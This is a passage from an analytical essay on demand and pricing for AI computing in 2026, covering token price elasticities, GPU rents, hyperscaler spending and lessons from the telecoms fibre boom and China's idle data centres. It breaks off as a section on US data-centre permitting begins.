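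Much of the extra use may also have replaced use of other models. Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points to 7.8 percent, while competitors' share fell by 5.3 points and that of other OpenAI models by 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that about three-quarters of the gain came from other companies. But shares must add up to 100 percent, so when one model's share rises, the others' combined share falls, even if none of them sells fewer tokens. Most of the big competitors sold more tokens than before, though Anthropic did not.

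The figures in OpenRouter's post are consistent with the discounts either increasing total use or only moving customers from one model to another. If competitors' total sales stayed level while their share fell from 92.9 to 87.6 percent, total use must have grown by 6 percent, and about four-fifths of Terra and Luna's growth was new to the marketplace. But OpenRouter was already growing. At the pace in Lisk's data, its total use would have risen by about 12 percent between the two periods without any discount. If it also rose by 12 percent with the discounts, competitors' sales grew by 6 percent instead of 12, and the discounts only moved customers between models.

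Some customers may have moved to OpenRouter from other sellers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud business matched OpenAI's new list prices on the same day, but not the further 50 percent discount on OpenRouter. A company that bought Luna from Amazon or directly from OpenAI could halve its bill by switching to OpenRouter. Such a switch would raise OpenRouter's figures without increasing the total use of Luna.

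The discounts ended on 14 August, and the price of both models doubled to OpenAI's new list price. Their combined daily use then rose by another 38 percent. OpenRouter said on X that the increase was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discounts, 32 percent kept using them afterwards, and 18 percent used at least as much as before. These figures cover only six days.

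The rise after the discounts is evidence that other factors outweighed a doubling of the price. Those factors presumably also affected demand during the discounts, so the elasticities of 1.9 and 1.1 include their effect. The rise also fits the argument that demand takes time to respond to price, if the large customers had tried the models at the discounted price and then moved regular work to them.

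OpenRouter has a commercial interest in the result. It charges customers a 5.5 percent fee when they buy credit, according to Demirer and colleagues, and it was assessing discounts on its own marketplace. Its analysis leaves out accounts that had stopped using the service, which would tend to make customers look more loyal than they were.

### When prices fall across the market

Ramp's data cover many sellers, so a business that switches from Anthropic to OpenAI doesn't count as new demand. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month, while spending on AI rose 1.65 percent in October. If both figures describe the same purchases, businesses bought about 29 percent more tokens. The implied elasticity is 1.07 if only price affected how much they bought.

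Other things did change. The share of businesses paying for AI grew by one percentage point that month, and customer-service departments were finding new uses for it. The average price also depends on which models companies use. If a company makes a cheaper model the default for its staff, the average falls even though no seller has cut its prices. The company then spends less for the same number of tokens, so demand seems not to respond to price at all.

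In August, Ramp's top 1 percent of firms, which account for most of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, reduced their AI spending per employee by 9.7 percent. Ramp warned that growth in tokens might not offset falling prices. Prices had fallen 41 percent since March, so businesses needed to buy 69 percent more tokens to keep spending level. Ramp also noted that many engineers take holidays in August and that estimates for such a small group are volatile. By October the group's spending was well above its August level, although prices had continued to fall. Monthly figures are evidently too noisy to show whether growth in tokens will offset falling prices.

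### Ordinary cloud computing

Estimates for cloud computing go back further. Hull and Sattath list studies of virtual machines, which are portions of a server that customers rent. One estimate of the elasticity for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 is 1.2. A 2026 study of several groups of machines finds average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. A 2025 study of machines rented on demand or at fluctuating spot prices finds an elasticity of about 0.5.

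These estimates are weak evidence of a trend, because the studies used different methods and different customers, and only one of the estimates is early. Early cloud customers may have been more sensitive to price than later ones, who had already built their systems around the cloud. If so, AI might follow the same path.

Cloud computing is still a useful comparison because its customers rent the machines themselves, as tenants of AI data centres do. Token prices reflect the price of computing less directly, since they also depend on software and the seller's margin.

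### From one seller to total demand

An investor in data centres needs to know how total spending on computing changes when its price falls everywhere. The available estimates address this question in different ways.

| Evidence | Elasticity | What it can show about total demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers of the same open model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | An upper limit for the first days or weeks, if the estimate is accurate |
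| Groups of models (Lisk) | 0.78 or 1.10 | Very little, because the method assumes the size of the market |
| GPT-5.6 discounts (OpenRouter) | 1.9 and 1.1 | That large price cuts can quickly shift use between models; the new demand could be most of the increase or none |
| Business spending in October 2026 (Kharazian) | 1.07 | The net result for many sellers together, with new uses and cheaper choices mixed in |
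| Virtual machines (Hull and Sattath) | 0.5 to 1.2 | That demand for an established form of computing can be inelastic |

The elasticity estimates below 1 are more informative about total demand than those above 1, because switching between products makes demand for any one of them look more sensitive to price than total demand is. When the estimate is low even with switching included, as in the later cloud studies, the elasticity of total demand over the same period is probably lower still. An elasticity of 1.1 or 1.9 for a single product is compatible with a total elasticity above or below 1.

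A better test would need all the main sellers to cut prices sharply at once, for reasons unrelated to demand, followed by a year or more of data on use. The models would also have to stay much the same throughout that period, and they have not done so since the market began.

Most of the elasticity figures are close to 1, so price cuts alone would leave total spending roughly unchanged. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price raises spending by only 7 percent. For revenue to grow as much as investors in data centres assume, most of the growth would have to come from better models and new uses.

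## What the computing market of 2026 shows

If price cuts alone leave total spending roughly where it was, investors in data centres need customers to want more computing at every price. Customers did for most of 2026, when rents for AI chips rose even though manufacturers delivered far more of them. In November some rents began to fall, and people in the industry disagree about what the fall means.

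### Spending plans and order books

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their spending plans for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July, then fell slightly in October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

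Advance orders are a closer measure of demand than capital spending, which reflects what companies expect to sell, and sellers describe these orders as very strong. According to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*, customers of Amazon's cloud business have also bought "a good chunk" of its 2028 capacity, though the claim excludes EC2, its basic server-rental service. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia expected demand for its products to exceed supply by about $100 billion the following year.

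Both companies have an interest in saying this. A customer who hears that capacity is nearly gone will order sooner and haggle less. Customers who fear a shortage may also order more than they need, so orders can overstate demand most when supply is tight. Nvidia has at least backed its forecast with purchase commitments that it will owe even if the forecast is wrong. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mostly for several years' supply of memory chips.

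### Rising rents and growing supply

Rents are better evidence of demand than order books, because tenants have to pay them. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported on 22 November that the rent for Nvidia's H100 had risen by nearly 60 percent in a year. The H100, released in 2022, is a Hopper chip, two generations behind Nvidia's newest. On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reported that rents for the newer B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60 percent since its launch.

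Supply was also growing quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Revenue also reflects prices, so the number of chips may have grown more slowly. In June, JPMorgan estimated that all manufacturers would ship a total of 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, up from 10.1 million in 2025.

When supply grows and demand stays the same, owners have to cut rents to fill the extra chips. If rents rise instead, customers must want more chips at any given rent. Suppose the number of chips rented doubles in a year while the rent rises 60 percent. With a price elasticity of 1, the higher rent alone would have cut the quantity customers wanted to 63 percent of its old level. They rented twice the old level, so demand at any given rent must have grown 3.2-fold. The increase is about 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 0.5 and 4-fold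 with an elasticity of 1.5, so demand more than doubles in all three cases.

However, demand for rented chips can rise without a matching rise in demand for computing. Some analysts quoted by 星島日報 attribute the rise in H100 rents to tight credit. A company that can't borrow to buy chips has to rent them, which pushes up rents even if it uses no more computing than it had planned. Hyperscalers also keep many new chips for themselves, so the supply for rent may have grown more slowly than shipments.

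Kress gave a different explanation, essentially the Jevons paradox. Token prices had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May, and this had increased use so much that customers needed more chips. Kress cited OpenRouter, where weekly token use had grown 35-fold in a year and 3.5-fold in the latest three months. Even if all of the price fall had come in those three months, spending there would still have risen by about 40 percent. But OpenRouter is one marketplace, and better models and promotions such as the GPT-5.6 discounts may explain some of its growth.

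Chip rents and token prices can't move in opposite directions indefinitely. From late August to late November, the rent for Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell chip, rose 48 percent while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49 percent, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A company that rented B200s at the market rate and cut its token prices as fast as Anthropic did would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep its margin. Software can improve that quickly for a while, but when it doesn't, the seller of tokens earns less and eventually offers less for chips.

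### The overhang of late November

On 24 November the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown", a few weeks after it had found rents still rising. Its main example was SpaceX, which had cut its prices for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 percent. Small tenants had been paying a premium because chips were scarce, and the cut brought their price down to roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for large clusters.

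SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which are Hopper chips. SpaceX was already offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate.

财联社, citing an article in The Information on unsold servers, reported that rents in multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, had just signed three- to five-year leases at 20 percent below the average October rent. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* said that some AI start-ups had rented too many servers and were quietly trying to get rid of some.

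The price index from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rental deals, shows smaller falls for most chips. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives the dollar figures below, and the peak prices are calculated from them.

| Chip | Peak rent per hour | Rent in late November | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B200 | $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |
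| B300 | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

B300 rents had thus peaked about a month before Kress told investors how much they had risen. Kress was comparing them with the launch price, so the claim could still be true, but it didn't show that rents had recently fallen.

The reported falls range from 9 to 40 percent partly because they concern different products. Ornn's B200 figure is for on-demand rental, whereas The Information's is for multi-year contracts, whose price depends on the rents both sides expect in later years. If they expect a chip to rent for $9 an hour this year, $6 next year and $3 the year after, a fair three-year contract costs about $6 an hour. If they then lower their expectations for the later years to $4 and $2, the contract price falls 17 percent to $5, although today's rent hasn't changed. A steep fall in contract rents therefore reflects lower expectations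 for 2027 and 2028 more than weak demand in November 2026.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the price cut but said that SpaceX's average rental price was rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported his claim that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. On 5 December, Musk publicly asked to rent computing power from other companies. SpaceX wanted it to run inference for its chatbot, Grok, so that it could use the unrented part of its Colossus 2 site entirely for training, according to 自由時報's *馬斯克公開急租輝達GB300算力！揭大型GPU叢集租金逆勢上漲* (2026).

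Such a split is technically plausible because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a company can spread inference over many small clusters. A surplus of small clusters could therefore exist alongside a shortage of large ones. But Musk has a financial interest in the claim because he has chips to rent out, and his post on X is weaker evidence than a signed lease would be. Outsiders can't check the claim because no public index separates large clusters from small ones.

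SemiAnalysis is the only source for the H200 report, and the sums involved are modest. At $5 an hour, 50,000 chips bring in about $180 million a month. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX far more, $3.1 billion a month, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in their agreement, from December 2026, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Anthropic may just be replacing old chips with new ones. The larger uncertainty is whether the agreement will last. Anthropic executives told financial analysts in November that it would not continue beyond the middle of 2027, while Musk says that Anthropic will very probably stay and wants much more capacity.

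### Where the spare chips came from

Part of the surplus has a political cause. New American rules stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and SemiAnalysis expects suppliers to redirect some of those chips to the United States. The rules remove customers from the world market but don't change what computing is worth to the remaining customers. They probably don't explain the whole surplus, because B300 rents had been falling since mid-October and the rules were still new in late November.

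New chips are a more lasting cause. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume sales. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers put it into use in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to reach 23.3 million in 2027, 43 percent more than in 2026. SpaceX has mostly short leases and many new chips arriving in 2027, so it has good reason to find tenants for its old chips before other owners try to do the same.

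财联社 also mentions higher financing costs and delays in building data centres. A company can't use more servers until it has a finished building to put them in, so servers can go unsold even when demand for computing is strong. But if a shortage of buildings were the only problem, chips already running would become more valuable and their rents would rise. Those rents also fell, so the shortage can't explain everything.

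### Rents are still far above costs

Even after the November falls, owners of existing chips were doing very well. The B200 rented for $9.07 an hour, more than four times the full hourly cost of $2.03 that Epoch AI estimated for the closely related GB200. Even a chip rented out only half the time would bring in more than twice its cost. By this test, the computing power of 2026 had found a use in the strongest sense, in which users pay enough to give investors a return.

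The margin is also a reason to expect lower rents. When a machine earns four times its cost, companies build more of them until the rent falls. Rents could halve without any weakness in demand, and most owners would still make money. Investors who assume that today's rents will last are at risk. Kress told analysts that a 1 GW data centre might earn nearly $50 billion a year. To earn that with the GB200s in Epoch AI's model, it would have to charge about $12 an hour for every chip, which is above every rent in the table for late November. If rents only covered the full cost, the same site would take in $8.5 billion a year. Lenders who accept the $50 billion figure can lose money even on a data centre that is full and covers its costs at lower rents.

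H100 rents were rising four years after the chip came out, so the six-year life that Google assumes for its servers looks reasonable. But the chips earned those rents during a shortage, and nobody yet knows what a four-year-old chip earns when new ones are plentiful.

### A few customers, and suppliers who support them

Whether high rents for computing power last depends on who the tenants are. Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Anthropic and Google together now account for more than half, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Google pays $920 million a month under an agreement that runs until June 2029. Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would come to $37 billion a year, but after early 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. From then on, SpaceX can count on only the next three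 months of Anthropic's payments, or about $9 billion.

This business began when SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 site to its other data centres, because of connection delays and mismatched chips, and let the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg). The deal is one of the year's best examples of demand finding a use for capacity, since a site that didn't suit its owner still attracted a tenant at a very high price. It also left SpaceX heavily dependent on Anthropic.

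Nvidia's sales are slightly less concentrated. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the third quarter, or 56 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Other customers, including smaller AI cloud companies, bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, and accounted for more than half of the growth. Many of these smaller companies have weak credit. Kress said that when a customer lacks an investment-grade rating, Nvidia asks whether a buyer further down the supply chain has committed to buying the computing power. This is a sensible precaution, but that buyer is often likely to be one of a few AI developers.

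It also means that the same demand can appear in several order books. If Anthropic promises to rent a data centre, the cloud company counts that promise among its future sales. Nvidia then counts the cloud company's chip order, and Nvidia's memory supplier counts Nvidia's order. Adding up the three would count one customer's plans three times, and all three could shrink if Anthropic changed its mind.

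Some suppliers also help their customers pay. The developer SB Energy plans nine buildings in Ohio that will provide OpenAI with about 4.25 GW under 20-year leases. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the project's credit. The guarantee takes effect for each building when it is finished, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Google has made a similar promise on the sites it backs for Anthropic. Martin describes how Nvidia uses its financial strength to turn AI developers' demand into sales, and notes that this adds to the chip shortage.

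The demand backed by Nvidia's guarantee is real, since OpenAI will use the buildings, and Nvidia loses nothing if OpenAI pays. But lenders who might have refused OpenAI's credit will accept Nvidia's, so part of the order book depends on Nvidia's willingness to take risks. OpenAI is most likely to stop paying if the market for AI services collapses, and Nvidia would then have to honour the guarantee while its own sales were falling.

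### Revenue against spending

Anthropic, a large data-centre tenant, spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of that to serve customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). In all of 2025 it spent $6.8 billion, about 40 percent of it on inference, if the press figures that Epoch AI collected are comparable. The share used to serve customers therefore appears to have fallen while total spending grew rapidly.

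Downing finds that Claude earns enough to cover the cost of serving its users. The filing also lists contracts for chips worth about $800 billion, which would last 45 years at the spending rate of early 2026. Anthropic will presumably spend the money over a much shorter period, so the contracts make sense only if its revenue multiplies or investors keep funding it. Investors were less enthusiastic by late November. Anthropic's shares closed below their issue price on 24 November, and Nvidia's had lost nearly half their value since October. However, the sudden resignation of Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, in mid-November makes that fall hard to interpret.

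Hyperscalers have much larger revenue, but they are using up the cash it brings in. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Google has also promised $924 billion in future purchases.

Google puts about 65 percent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres. If all four companies split their investment this way, and the equipment lasted six years and the buildings 20, their 2026 investment alone would add roughly $92 billion a year to their costs for the next six years. They would also have to cover electricity and staff before making any profit. Their 2027 investment would add further costs.

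Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow fast enough, by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Meta's case depends more on costs. Meta says its AI system, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run and will become profitable once revenue is large enough and efficiency has improved more than tenfold, which it expects within a year. If Muse became ten times as efficient, people would have to use it ten times as much for Meta to need as many chips as before.

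## What earlier building booms show

Efficiency gains like the one Meta expects can leave a company with more capacity than its customers need. This happened to American telecoms companies around 2000, when new equipment multiplied the capacity of their optical fibre far faster than customers found uses for it. Their boom is the closest precedent for the present one. This section also covers the history of computer sales, old forecasts of computers' electricity use and China's recent data centres.

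### The fibre boom

National fibre-optic routes in the United States grew from about 104,000 miles in 1996 to 396,000 in 2001, according to Hogendorn (2004) in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*. The companies were building for internet traffic that they believed was doubling about every three months. In 1998 the Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman compared bandwidth to an attic: "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used."

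Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traces the figure to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom. Government reports repeated it with WorldCom as their only source. People familiar with the matter told Dreazen that UUNet routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied any intention to mislead and said the figure had always referred to capacity. Either way, investors were treating network growth as evidence of demand for more networks.

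Internet traffic really did double about every three months in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in the general public. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, showed in 1998 that it had since returned to doubling about once a year. Odlyzko later explained in *Internet growth* why the popular claim of doubling every three months was implausible. At that rate, traffic would have grown 16-fold a year, or almost 17-million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Every internet user would then have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

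Builders also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network, although the internet was only a tenth of it. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* gives the 1997 shares and growth rates in the table below. The last column extends those growth rates over four years.

| Use of long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size four years later (1997 total = 100) |
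| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

This fourfold growth matches Odlyzko's estimate of the actual increase. Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of installed fibre fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand raised each fibre's capacity 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, or 125 times as much as demand. The plans made sense to anyone who believed that internet traffic was growing 16-fold a year, because total demand would then have risen about 6,600-fold and the new capacity would have met less than a tenth of it.

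### How much of the fibre was wasted

Dreazen reports that 2.7 percent of American fibre was in use in 2002. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) cites an estimate that 10 percent of fibres carried traffic and that those fibres used 10 percent of their channels, which comes to 1 percent of potential capacity.

Such figures exaggerate the waste. Most of the cost of a fibre route is in digging and the right to cross the land, so it makes sense for a company that has opened a trench to lay spare strands. A single cable could hold 432. The company can wait until it has customers before buying the expensive equipment that "lights" a fibre so it can carry data. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reports that Qwest, one of the builders, put the cost of lighting a fibre at one to two times the cost of laying it. Networks also need spare capacity for breakdowns and busy periods.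 *Is Fiber Glut Real?* reports a claim by the consultancy TeleChoice that more than 63 percent of routes between major cities were at or near capacity, but one of TeleChoice's main clients was a fibre company.

The fall in bandwidth prices is harder to dismiss. Prices dropped by an average of 65 percent a year over the two years before Dreazen's article, or 88 percent in all. A carrier whose traffic doubled in a year while its price fell 65 percent would have lost 30 percent of its revenue. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that in 2001 a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $1.8 million, down from $12 million in 1999.

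Extra capacity did not create much extra traffic either. Odlyzko found that when SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, tripled the capacity of its badly congested transatlantic link in December 1998, traffic growth rose only briefly. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic on the link grew about 20-fold (88 percent a year) and capacity about 100-fold (165 percent a year). Unlike the highways in Duranton and Turner's study, the link did not fill up. One academic network can't represent the whole internet, but the steady growth suggests that people needed time to find new uses, and that cheap bandwidth did little to speed this up.

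### Who lost money, and what was used later

By 2002 almost all of the 19 national networks Hogendorn counted were bankrupt. *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in Communications of the ACM, reports more than 60 telecoms bankruptcies. Worldwide, the industry had run up over $1 trillion of debt and its shares lost $4 trillion, according to Noam (2006).

A company could forecast demand correctly and still fail. *Re: The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023), a message to a mailing list for network operators, gives the example of Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables. Its business plan correctly assumed that traffic would double every year. But the company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. Rivals encouraged by false growth figures obtained all three, and many of them failed along with Global Crossing.

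Hogendorn disputes that there was much physical overbuilding. Many "national" networks consisted largely of routes leased from or swapped with competitors, so several companies counted the same trench in their mileage. The total length of owned routes roughly doubled between 1996 and 2001, from 101,000 miles to 211,000. Hogendorn blames the ruinous competition mainly on the owners' willingness to lease to so many rivals. This correction is useful, but it concerns the length of routes, and most of the extra capacity came from more strands and better equipment on each route. The AI industry has similar chains of leases, from data-centre developers to cloud companies to AI developers, so several companies can sell computing capacity from the same building.

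Demand for fibre did come, but much of what had been laid was too old by then. Companies installed 19 million miles of new fibre in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000, while much of the old capacity was still unused. Odlyzko's impression from talking to people in the industry is that much of the fibre laid around 2000 never carried any data, because better fibre came on the market. The empty plastic ducts beside it proved more useful, since companies could pull new fibre through them without digging. Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025) reports that Lumen, which now owns most of these ducts, is using them for cables between AI data centres, about 25 years after the boom.

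Whether the fibre networks found a use therefore depends on which of the three meanings is intended. Much of the unlit fibre did not find a use even in the weakest sense, because a company that couldn't justify buying the equipment to light a strand had no use for it, even if it was free. Networks that already had customers could often cover their running costs, and many kept operating through bankruptcy. Most of the original investors did not get their money back, but some later owners probably did, because they had bought the networks cheaply. Level 3, which Grubman had been recommending, lost more than 95 percent of its share value but survived and bought weaker rivals.

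### Computers as a share of the economy

Computing has a much better record. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) measured the speed and cost of 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers. The baseline is a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Computing performance had improved on that baseline by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, mostly after the Second World War.

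Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1 percent of GDP in 2000, according to Epoch AI. The share had fallen to about 0.6 percent when Epoch AI wrote its essay in early 2025. Because GDP had nearly tripled in dollar terms, spending was still about 70 percent higher than in 2000, but inflation accounts for most of that increase.

Slower technical progress does not explain the change. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the long-run decline in the cost of computation remained rapid after 2000 and slowed only from the mid-2010s. Costs therefore fell quickly both while computing's share of GDP was rising and while it was shrinking. The share rose before 2000 because new uses brought computers into nearly every office and many homes. After that, new products arrived too slowly to raise it further,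 as the saturation argument would predict.

AI has probably already reversed the decline. If the four largest hyperscalers all split their 2026 investment as Google does, they will spend about $475 billion on servers and networking equipment, or roughly 1.5 percent of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reported in July 2026 that information-processing equipment's share of American businesses' equipment had returned to a level last seen in the early 2000s.

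For most of the period up to 2000, computing found a use in the strongest sense, because customers paid enough to keep a growing industry in business. But the long-run trend did not protect everyone who invested at the wrong time. American businesses cut their spending on computers, software and communications equipment by almost 17 percent in 2001, and real growth became strong again only in 2003. Google assumes that a server has a useful life of six years, so a two-year slump would take up a third of it.

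### Forecasts of computers' electricity use

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in Forbes that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within about ten years. They thought computers already used 13 percent. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and several colleagues checked the calculation and found that it greatly overstated how much power each machine drew. They estimated that office and network equipment used about 2 percent of the country's electricity, or 3 percent with telecoms equipment and electronics manufacturing included.

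The rebuttal held up for a long time. A 2020 study by Eric Masanet, Koomey and others found that data-centre computing grew about 550 percent from 2010 to 2018 while electricity use rose only about 6 percent, so each unit of computing needed 84 percent less electricity. Servers had improved, operators ran more jobs on each one, and work had moved from small, badly cooled server rooms to large, efficient sites.

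Some of those savings were available only once. After a company has moved its work out of an inefficient server room, it can't make the same saving again, and a site that already uses little energy for cooling has little left to save. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report, American data centres' electricity use rose from 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 176 in 2023, when it made up 4.4 percent of the national total. The laboratory expected that share to reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, with AI servers as a main cause. The effect on the whole power system was still small by mid-2026, when the Stanford lab found that growth in American electricity generation had risen only slightly and growth in total energy use had not risen.

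In the 2010s, customers paid for new computing capacity, and the large cloud companies made good profits. But a power company that had built plants for the 1999 forecast would not have sold their output to data centres. Demand for computing and demand for its inputs, such as electricity, can diverge for a decade and then rise together. People who extrapolated from the flat electricity use of 2018 were also wrong within a few years.

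### China's idle data centres

A more recent warning, from China, involves AI chips themselves. After ChatGPT appeared, China's central government encouraged AI infrastructure, and local governments, state companies and private investors announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing two Chinese news outlets, reported that as much as 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100 chips had fallen 58 percent, from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

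Many of the investors had no experience with AI. They had built sites for training models just as demand was shifting towards inference. The sites were often in remote provinces where electricity was cheap, but customers prefer inference sites closer to users. Some chips were too weak, or too poorly connected to each other, for large models. A few owners were more interested in the cheap loans, land and power that came with a data centre than in selling computing.

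In July 2025 Reuters reported that many of the Chinese data centres were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. The government was planning a national network to sell the surplus and had begun to examine new projects more strictly. Meanwhile, China's use of AI grew 300-fold, from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion in mid-2025, according to its National Data Administration.

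The idle sites did not necessarily fill up, even with national growth on this scale. Chinese AI companies were still using advanced chips in Southeast Asia when the new American rules of late 2026 stopped them. They would have had less reason to go abroad if the spare chips at home had been as good. China thus seems to have had too many weak or badly placed chips and too few of the best ones. In 2025 much of the surplus did not find a use in any of the three senses, even though total demand was rising fast.

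### How long an asset can wait

A surplus does less damage if the asset lasts until demand catches up. Suppose a company builds twice as much capacity as customers will buy at a price that covers its full cost. The surplus lasts one year if demand doubles every year, but almost four years if demand grows by 20 percent a year. In four years an empty duct loses little value, but a chip with a six-year life will have used up nearly two-thirds of it and will have to compete with better chips for the rest.

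The short life of chips also has an advantage for the industry, though not for the first investors. If owners stop buying, about a sixth of a stock of six-year chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so a glut shrinks even without new demand. Fibre, by contrast, stayed in the ground, and networks that came out of bankruptcy with less debt could undercut the companies that were still solvent. An AI glut would probably be shorter than the one in fibre, but the original buyers would lose more of what they had paid for.

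The data-centre boom most clearly resembles the telecoms boom in how supply grew. In telecoms, better equipment on fibre that companies had already laid added far more capacity than digging did. Better software likewise gets more tokens from chips that are already running, so a count of new data centres understates the growth in the supply of tokens.

The present market also differs from the fibre market. Most of the fibre was unused, whereas AI companies in 2026 were paying high rents even for four-year-old chips. Those rents don't rule out a later fall, but AI investors can look for the kind of early warning that appeared in the fibre boom, when revenue fell relative to the size of the network well before the bankruptcies. Hogendorn divided American telecoms revenue by the miles of national fibre routes and set the result for 1990 at 1. It was still 1.05 in 1996, but dropped to 0.64 in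 1998 and 0.35 in 2001. The nearest equivalent for AI is revenue per chip-hour, which rose for most of 2026. The falls in November are too recent to show a trend.

These cases can't show how fast demand for AI will grow. Demand for fibre depended on people finding uses for more data, and demand for computers depended on new products that people would buy, while AI may be able to take over paid work directly. But the cases do show that even when demand doubles every year, there can be idle capacity and heavy losses if supply grows faster or ends up in the wrong place.

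Earlier building booms also suggest that an AI data centre's building and grid connection might remain useful after a crash. They can be used for new chips when the old ones are obsolete, much as the old ducts took new fibre. Their value will depend on their location. Lumen has to lease ducts on 55 more routes because the old ones do not go everywhere AI companies now need them.

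## Planning permission and environmental permits in the United States

A data centre's location determines who has to approve it. Local and state bodies make most of the decisions, and federal agencies are involved mainly when a project needs federal land, money or permits.

### By-right approval, special-use permits and rezoning

A zoning ordinance divides a city or county into districts and lists the uses permitted in each. If a district permits data centres by right, the developer submits a site plan, and staff check it against written rules, such as those on height, drainage and distance from neighbours. Staff must approve a plan that meets the rules, even if it is unpopular.

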